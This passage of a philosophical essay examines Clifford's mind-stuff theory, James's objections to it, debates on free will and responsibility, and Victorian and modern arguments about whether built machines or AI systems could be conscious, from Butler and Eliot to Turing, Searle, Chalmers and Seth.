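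Clifford held that a mind requires organisation. In the lecture, he identified this organisation with the definite channels along which disturbances run in the brain, and with the links that form between channels disturbed together, like the string between the two house bells. In 1878 he described it in mental terms, saying that a stream of feelings is a consciousness if at every moment it contains new feelings, fainter repetitions of earlier ones, and links between those repetitions. A stone has no such organisation. Clifford doesn't mention nerve tissue in either description, which matters for the question of whether a built machine could have a mind.

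The Spectator called the 1878 paper "one of the cleverest bits of pure superstition we ever met with". A man feels nothing when a piece of his hair is cut, and the reviewer argued that one might as well infer from insensible hair that matter has no mind-stuff as infer from sensitive nerves that all matter has some. Clifford can answer that the man would feel nothing even if his hair contained mind-stuff, because that mind-stuff is not linked to his stream of feelings. But then no observation could distinguish hair that contains mind-stuff from hair that does not.

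Clifford used the need for organisation to argue that there are no minds without brains. All the consciousness we know of goes with a brain, but he thought that this alone should only make us cautious about claims of minds without brains, as people were rightly cautious about stories of black swans when every known swan was white. He held that if the exact correspondence between mind and brain has an explanation, as he expected, we can be practically certain that neither occurs without the other. But an explanation alone doesn't justify that certainty, since the movements of a pianist's fingers explain why certain notes sound, yet the pianist can exist without the piano.

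If mind-stuff is the right explanation, however, Clifford's conclusion that there is no mind without a brain is much harder to avoid. A mind would then be the reality that appears to other people as a working brain. A mind without a brain would be an organised material thing that affected nothing else, or "immaterial matter". Clifford replied that whether there could be a brain nobody is able to see or weigh is a question for physics, and he said of a world of atoms and ether that "there is no room in it for ghosts".

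He also asked whether the whole universe might be a vast brain, with a conscious mind as its inner reality. The physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond had rejected this idea, and Clifford agreed with him, since the spaces between the planets have no channels and form no links. When he considered whether the stars might be atoms in some enormous organism, he said, "I am sure I do not know," but added that such an organism could not know about events on earth or will them. A distant, dark brain could affect the solar system only by its weight. He concluded that, during the period for which we have evidence, no intelligence except that of animals on the planets has had a part in events in the solar system. He was arguing against belief in Providence, and his conclusion shows how little comfort he expected from a universe made entirely of mind-stuff.

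### Whether the mind does anything after all

Clifford still said in the lecture that mind and body do not interfere with each other, which is an odd way to put it if mind-stuff is the reality behind matter. The event that a physiologist would see as a signal in the brain would, in itself, be part of a decision, so the decision would help to produce the movement of the hand. All causation would be between pieces of mind-stuff, and physics would describe how it looks from outside.

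The doctrine of mind-stuff also helps with a gap in Clifford's parallelism, which gave the sensation of a sudden flash no mental predecessor. If the light and the retina are mind-stuff too, the sensation has a cause of its own kind outside the person's consciousness. But the doctrine undermines his claim that it is nonsense to say the will influences matter. He defined the material brain as a perception in the mind of whoever observes it. If a surgeon could watch a patient's brain during a decision, the patient's will would produce that perception in the surgeon.

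The laws of mind-stuff are copies of physical laws, which do not describe how anything feels. If the mind-stuff behind a burn felt delightful but obeyed the same laws, James's question about why harmful things hurt would arise again. A defender of mind-stuff can reply that the painful quality is what obeys the law, so a different quality might behave differently. This reply is coherent, and epiphenomenalists cannot make it. But Clifford's account does not explain why the painful quality should go with pulling away rather than reaching out.

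Clifford's view also raises a doubt about whether a whole mind can cause anything. He held that reason, intelligence and will belong to the compound and not to its elements. If the elements produce every effect by their own laws, a decision acts only through its parts, as a wheel does. That may be enough to make the decision a cause, since we accept that wheels have effects. But a wheel is nothing more than its parts in a certain arrangement, and James denied that a mind could be merely an arrangement of parts.

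### A hundred feelings and one more

James devoted a chapter of the *Principles*, "The Mind-Stuff Theory", to the idea that small feelings add up to larger ones. The most persuasive evidence for it came from Herbert Spencer. We hear taps as separate noises at up to about sixteen a second, but as a continuous musical tone when they come faster. Spencer concluded that units of feeling had fused. James replied that the fusion may happen in the nerves, before there is any feeling. Slow electric shocks to the nerve of a frog's muscle produce a series of twitches, while rapid shocks produce one steady contraction. The brain may likewise turn thousands of vibrations into a single process, accompanied by a single feeling.

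His main objection was logical. A hundred feelings packed together as closely as possible would each remain "shut in its own skin", unaware of the others. Any consciousness of the whole group would be a hundred-and-first feeling, which nobody could have deduced from the hundred. Similarly, if twelve men are each told one word of a sentence and then stood in a row or jammed together, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence, however hard each man thinks of his word.

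James argued that things other than feelings combine only by acting together on something else. Muscle fibres pull jointly because they share a tendon. Water is the same hydrogen and oxygen atoms in a new arrangement, and its new properties are the effects those atoms now have on our senses and on other substances. A pile of marble grains can be one statue to a spectator. But a feeling does not depend on a spectator, so a hundred feelings cannot be one feeling merely by looking like one to somebody else.

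Clifford had a partial answer, which is that the twelve men lack the links that a mind requires. Following Hume, he held that the unity of consciousness appears only after the moment of feeling, when we reflect, and that it consists in the power to connect our memories of two feelings that we had at the same instant. But even if the twelve men passed notes, no one would read the sentence until one of them had all twelve words, and his reading of it would be a single state of mind that takes in every word. Links may explain how such a state comes about. But connecting two feelings in memory requires awareness of both together, and James said that no collection of separate feelings could supply this.

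Another of James's objections does not apply to Clifford's theory. James argued that if feelings fused by themselves, cutting the brain should not divide consciousness, because the mind-stuff on either side could still combine across the cut. But Clifford held that mental links follow laws that correspond to physical laws, so a severed nerve path is how a broken mental link looks from outside.

James preferred to pair each whole thought with the activity of the whole brain, but he admitted that "whole brain" is only our name for a multitude of molecules. If the molecules are the only physical realities, their mental counterparts should be small too, and he found himself "thrust right back upon something like the mind-stuff theory". He thought "the line of least logical resistance" was to suppose a soul on which the many brain processes could act together, but he did not rely on one in the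 rest of the book.

Philosophers now call James's difficulty the combination problem. Clifford faces a particular form of it, because his elements are not even felt. David Chalmers used "panprotopsychism" in 2013 for views on which much of the world has properties that are precursors of consciousness, and Pessoa accordingly used it as the title of his translation. But if mind-stuff is only a precursor, feeling must begin somewhere between the molecule and the jellyfish, and the continuity argument was supposed to rule this out.

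According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, process philosophers, who are panpsychists influenced by A. N. Whitehead, attribute experience only to genuine individuals, such as animals, cells and atoms, and not to mere collections, such as rocks and tables. This agrees with Clifford about stones, but it leaves open what makes an animal, unlike a rock, a single individual.

Philip Goff, a panpsychist at Durham University, has proposed that a special relation, which he calls phenomenal bonding, joins small subjects of experience into a larger one. We should not expect to find this relation by introspection, because each of us can introspect only one mind. This makes the proposal hard to support or refute. Luke Roelofs instead rejects James's premise that each feeling is closed off from all others. On Roelofs's view, an experience can belong both to a part of a brain and to the whole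 person, so the person's experience need not be an addition to the parts' experiences. Even so, in James's example of twelve men who each think of one word of a sentence, someone who shared all twelve thoughts would not obviously be aware of the whole sentence.

Other philosophers avoid having to explain minds as combinations of smaller ones by treating the universe itself as the basic conscious subject and individual minds as aspects of it. They have to explain how one mind can contain many minds that know nothing of each other. They also have to reject Clifford's test for a mind, because the empty space between the planets fails it.

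## Natural automata, built automata and the question of conscious machines

Clifford knew that many people disliked being called automata, and he thought they were wrongly picturing a machine like a clockwork figure, which someone builds to carry out definite intentions. He said we are naturally horrified by the idea that a German student put us together as Frankenstein put together his monster. But he held that we had no such maker and that "we made ourselves."

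Clifford argued that the actions of each generation help to determine what the next will be like, and that natural selection has built our ancestors' actions into us. In this sense, he added, each of us is responsible for what the human race will become. He did not mean that each person creates his own character.

Natural selection preserves inherited differences that help their owners to leave offspring. It does not store up our ancestors' actions, most of which have left no trace in our bodies. Even if the race did make itself, a baby has no more say in its constitution than Frankenstein's creature had. Clifford's answer may reassure someone who fears serving a designer's purposes, but it will not help someone who fears having a character he did not choose.

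Mary Shelley's novel is also an awkward example for Clifford. Her creature learns to speak by watching a family in a cottage, and it does things its maker never intended. In Clifford's terms it is an automaton rather than a puppet, because nobody else controls its movements.

Clifford used this distinction to claim Kant as an ally. He took Kant to define free will as the power to originate events independently of foreign causes, and said that an automaton has exactly this power. But Kant had already dismissed this sort of freedom in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) as the freedom of a turnspit, which also moves by itself once somebody has wound it up. Kant held that a cause inside the agent still takes away freedom if it lies in the past, because the agent can no longer control it.

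### Responsibility

People commonly objected that automata could not be responsible for what they do. Clifford argued that only automata could be:

1. I am responsible for an action only if I am the one who does it.
2. I do an action only if it follows from my character and the circumstances.
3. If physical causes stop applying at some point in my brain, what happens there does not follow from my character.
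4. So I am not responsible for the result, "because it is not I that do it".

He used "character" to mean the way a person's mind handles sensations and draws conclusions from them. Character stays much the same through life, though everything that happens to the person changes it slightly.

The Spectator replied that Clifford had made a man responsible "only for what he cannot help doing", such as the twitch of his eyebrows or a tendency to consumption. Courts regularly refuse to punish people for what they could not help. They pity even the lunatic, who may be to blame for his madness but usually cannot help the crimes he commits while mad.

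Clifford has a good answer about the eyebrows, since he had said that when a man blinks by reflex, his body blinks, not he himself. He described character as showing only in voluntary actions, where the nerve signal takes the loop-line through the cerebral hemispheres.

The courts do not clearly support The Spectator either. Anger reports that Victorian defendants sometimes pleaded that they had acted while unconscious, as in sleepwalking. That plea excuses a man because the act did not come from his own deliberation, a reason close to Clifford's principle. Courts do not acquit a poisoner on the ground that his greed and circumstances made the poisoning certain. But Clifford cannot attribute the sleepwalker's innocence to a lack of conscious guidance, since on his theory consciousness never guides anyone. He has to treat the missing consciousness as a sign that the signal took a different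 route through the brain.

The two sides disagree about the second premise. *The Spectator* argued that a responsible person must have had a "true choice", and attributed that choice to a free, momentary self rather than to the sum of the person's earlier tendencies. Carpenter likewise argued in *On the Doctrine of Human Automatism* that our conviction that we can choose requires an Ego "unconditioned by material states and physical forces".

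Clifford could ask what makes such a self's choice the person's own. If a kind man's momentary self chooses cruelty and nothing in the man explains the choice, it is hard to see why he should be blamed. If something in him does explain it, his character is the cause. The Spectator could ask in return why anyone deserves blame for a character he never chose. Philosophers now call Clifford's side compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for actions that earlier causes determined, and they still disagree about it.

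The Spectator also predicted that people who believed the doctrine would stop making an effort. It imagined the Scots, whom it thought unusually good at applying abstract ideas, becoming convinced that they were automata. It asked why a Scot should then refuse whisky, if he will drink or abstain as inevitably as a clock goes right or wrong: "Why not, therefore, drift, if drifting be the easier?"

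This overlooks that the effort may be one of the causes. A man who stays sober only by struggling would drink if he did not struggle, even if it was certain that he would struggle. In Clifford's view, the part of the struggle that moves his hand away from the bottle happens in his brain, and the feeling of effort accompanies it.

Believers might slacken even without a good reason. Clifford called it utterly untrue that his conclusions destroy the motive for good conduct. He traced that motive to social instincts bred into people over hundreds of generations. In 2008 the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that people cheated more after reading a passage that denied free will, but later attempts to reproduce the effect failed. The Spectator's prediction therefore has little experimental support, although no experiment has tested it on a whole nation.

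### A clock, a flute player and a brain made of metal

Clifford never asked in the lecture whether a built machine could be conscious, so any verdict on a particular machine is an inference from his premises. The relevant premises are that some mental or nearly mental fact goes with every motion of matter, and that a mind needs channels that become linked when disturbances run along them together.

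A clock is an automaton, and its wheels would contain some mind-stuff, as a stone does. But the clock has no mind, because two wheels that turn together for a year do not become any more likely to set each other moving.

The eighteenth-century French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson built a mechanical figure that played a real flute with its breath and fingers. Huxley had asked whether the wounded sergeant in his essay was in the same condition as one of Vaucanson's automata. Clifford's test concerns organisation, not resemblance. By that test the flute player has no more of a mind than the clock, although it imitates a person far better. A rotating cylinder fixes every movement in advance, and playing two notes together never leads the figure to associate them.

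Clifford probably examined the plans for a much more capable machine, Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine. Ptak (2019) reproduces a committee's report on the engine, printed in *Nature* in 1878. The committee included a "Prof. Clifford", almost certainly W. K. Clifford. Babbage had designed the engine to carry out any sequence of arithmetical operations. Punched cards would supply the numbers, other cards would prescribe the operations, and columns of wheels would store the results. Only a small part of the arithmetical unit had been assembled. The committee had no doubt that a working engine would be useful, but called the engine "not more than a theoretical possibility" in its present state. It expected construction to cost tens of thousands of pounds and did not recommend it.

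The committee's conclusions concern the engine's cost, strength and usefulness, and don't mention minds. By Clifford's test, the engine would not have a mind. It could store a result and use it later, but carrying out two operations together would not make it more likely to follow one with the other next time, because the cards would determine which operation came next.

If somebody built a metal machine with channels like a brain's, and those channels formed links as a brain's do, Clifford's premises suggest that it would have a mind. Being made of metal would not rule this out, because Clifford holds that mind-stuff goes with all matter. Having a designer would not rule it out either, since that affects whose purposes the machine serves, not whether it feels anything. If the machine learned most of its habits after leaving the workshop, even the contrast with Frankenstein's creature would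 begin to weaken.

There are two reasons to be careful with this inference. First, Clifford also held that each element of consciousness corresponds to an element of the brain's action, so a metal brain might have feelings quite unlike ours. Second, his test is too easy to pass if we take it literally, because he never said how much organisation is enough. A pair of bells that grew a string between them would have channels and a link, but it is hard to believe that they would have a mind.

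His test also does not obviously apply to a computer program that simulates a brain. The simulated channels are numbers in memory, while the computer's electrical disturbances run through circuits laid out quite differently from those channels. Clifford described physical channels, so the case for a mind is stronger for the metal brain than for the simulation, even if both give the same answers.

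### Butler's dilemma

Samuel Butler published his satirical novel *Erewhon* in 1872, two years before Clifford's lecture, so the lecture did not influence it. The people of Erewhon have destroyed their machines because of a treatise, which the narrator translates in *The Book of the Machines*.

The treatise argues from continuity, as Clifford later would. The earth was once a hot ball, and an observer who knew no science would have thought that nothing conscious could ever come from it. Machines have little consciousness now, but so do molluscs, and machines are improving much faster than animals. The treatise also questions whether anybody can draw a line between machines and living things, since a hen's eggshell is as much a device for holding an egg as an egg-cup is.

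He then describes a plant that closes its petals on a fly but ignores a drop of rain, and asks, "If this is unconsciousness, where is the use of consciousness?" Huxley's discussion of frogs raised the same question two years later.

The treatise's main argument is a dilemma. If actions that we call mechanical involve more consciousness than we thought, the higher machines may already contain the germs of it. If plants and crystals have none, human beings descend from things that were not conscious at all, and conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones in the same way. The argument does not depend on which possibility is true. Clifford accepted the first and thought that evolution excluded the second.

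But while the dilemma removes one reason for thinking that conscious machines are impossible, it gives no reason to expect them. The writer expects them because machines are improving quickly, but such progress need not lead towards feeling. He admires the watch for being smaller than the clocks it came from. By Clifford's test, watches could go on getting smaller and more accurate for another twenty million years without acquiring a mind.

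The writer nevertheless wants to destroy the more advanced machines while people still can. He does not think it will ever be safe to put much trust in a machine's moral sense.

### Eliot's mute orations

In *Shadows of the Coming Race* (1879), George Eliot imagined machines that replace us and feel nothing. Her narrator, Theophrastus, has seen a device at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and drops each to the right or the left. He has also heard of "a machine for drawing the right conclusion". He supposes that machines will eventually repair and reproduce themselves, and that natural selection will drive human beings out. He imagines the earth full of "mute orations, mute rhapsodies, mute discussions", with nobody to hear them. The machines will manage perfectly well without consciousness, which on this view is "an idle parasite on the grand sequence of things".

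His friend Trost objects that machines are extensions of our limbs and depend on us. Another writer in *Erewhon* defends machines in much the same way.

Theophrastus's conclusion does not follow, though he presents it as logical. If consciousness does nothing, it does no harm, so natural selection would not favour machines without it. His machines would win because they are stronger and more exact, and they would win just as easily if they were conscious. He hides this by describing consciousness as noisy and fussy, which gives it an effect. He also assumes that the machines feel nothing. On Clifford's premises, that would depend on their internal organisation, and a machine capable of a parliamentary debate might well be organised enough to feel.

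Eliot probably did not mean the argument to be convincing. At the end, Trost asks whose premises these are, and Theophrastus answers that they are floating about in the air like germs and that "Nobody really holds them". Small (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reads the piece as a parody of writing about the future, in which neither man reasons well. She warns against assuming that the narrator's view is Eliot's own.

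Small traces its title to Edward Bulwer Lytton's novel *The Coming Race* (1871), and says that the Bank's automatic coin-weighers had been in use since 1851. *George Eliot among the Machines* (2024) identifies the machine for drawing conclusions as the "Logical Piano" of William Stanley Jevons, an economist and logician. The user typed premises on a keyboard, and the machine removed the combinations of terms that contradicted them, leaving those still possible. It could not check whether the premises were true, which explains the narrator's joke that somebody will soon improve it into an automaton for finding true premises.

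The same chapter connects Eliot's thinking with the work on "Animal Automatism" by Lewes, her partner and Huxley's opponent over the frogs. Anger, in *The Poetry of Conscious Automatism* (2024), discusses Eliot and Butler together with Lewes and Huxley. She argues that Huxley's theory moved consciousness from science to literature without making it less important. These studies tie Eliot's piece to the dispute that Clifford had joined, but it would be only a guess that she drew on his lecture in particular.

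### Is the right organisation enough?

William James names Clifford's lecture in *Are We Automata?*, so its influence on the later dispute about whether feelings have effects is well documented. Its connection with arguments about computers is mostly a resemblance. Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, listed Butler's chapters on machines in the bibliography of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), but nothing by Clifford.

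Turing was answering the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet from thoughts and emotions it has felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to *be* the machine. He said the same is true of other people, but by polite convention we assume that everyone thinks. He suggested that a machine that could answer searching questions about its sonnet would deserve similar treatment.

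Clifford also thought that we infer other people's minds by analogy, guided by a social instinct without which people could not have lived together. But other people resemble us in their brains as well as their conversation. A machine that talks well but is organised very differently inside might therefore pass Turing's test and fail Clifford's.

The philosopher John Searle denied in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) that running a program could be enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows English instructions for opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes. The pipes match the connections in a Chinese speaker's brain, and the right Chinese answers come out. Searle held that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy only the pattern of the brain's activity, not its power to cause mental states.

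In Clifford's terms, Searle's water pipes are a puppet, since somebody has to work the valves. If the pipes worked their own valves and formed their own links, Clifford's premises would favour attributing a mind to them. Searle would still deny that they had one, because he thought the brain's biology might matter as well as its pattern. He accepted that a machine could be conscious, and said that we are ourselves machines that can think.

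David Chalmers argued for the opposite conclusion in 1995. He imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do exactly the same jobs, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness has gone by the end, either it vanished when the surgeons replaced a single neuron, or it faded gradually while the person still sincerely reported bright colours. Chalmers found both implausible, and concluded that anything with the same fine-grained organisation has the same experience.

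This resembles Clifford's argument from the continuity of evolution, and the same reply applies, since small changes can have sudden effects. The argument also assumes that a chip can do everything relevant that a neuron does, which the neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects in "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism" (2025). Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on our being organisms that have to keep themselves alive. In his view, a neuron's signalling is so bound up with its metabolism that nobody can separate the computation from the cell and run it on something else. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current lines, but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things.

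Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues take computation more seriously in "Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems" (2025). They derive a list of features from scientific theories of consciousness and look for those features in AI systems. One is a "global workspace", which makes selected information available to many specialised processes at once. Several of these theories imply that the right computation would be enough for consciousness on any hardware. Butlin and colleagues think that the more of these features a system has, the more seriously we should take the possibility that it is conscious.

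Clifford would agree with them that consciousness does not require living tissue. But he would also want to know what was physically happening in the hardware, which a list of computational features leaves out.

### Could an unconscious machine do the same?

Clifford said that the only reason to regard the human body as more than a very complicated machine is that other people are conscious. His remark suggests the idea of a body exactly like ours, with the same brain and behaviour but no feelings, which philosophers call a zombie. Chalmers argued in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that zombies are conceivable, although he did not think they could exist under the actual laws of nature. He used them to argue that physical facts alone do not explain consciousness.

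Clifford's theory of mind-stuff rules out zombies, meaning physical copies of people that lack consciousness. If a person's brain is really their consciousness as other people perceive it, nobody can copy the brain and leave the consciousness out. His parallelism alone seems to allow zombies, because the physical series would be the same without the mental one.

But Eliot's machines do our work by other means rather than by copying us, and such machines might feel nothing even if zombies are impossible. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, relies on this possibility in his essay "We must build AI for people; not to be a person" (2025). He argues that developers will soon be able to build AI that shows all the outward signs of consciousness, and that they should avoid doing so because people will start to demand rights for it. He says there is no evidence that present systems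 are conscious. He does not show that a system with all the outward signs would lack consciousness, and Butlin and colleagues would want to examine how it worked before deciding.

Asking a machine whether it is conscious would tell us little. On Clifford's view, when a woman says that her tooth hurts, a process in her brain moves her lips, and the pain merely accompanies that process. We can still trust her because we believe that pain accompanies the process that produces those words in brains like ours. A chatbot trained on billions of human sentences can produce the same words by a different process, and we have no such reason to think that pain accompanies it.
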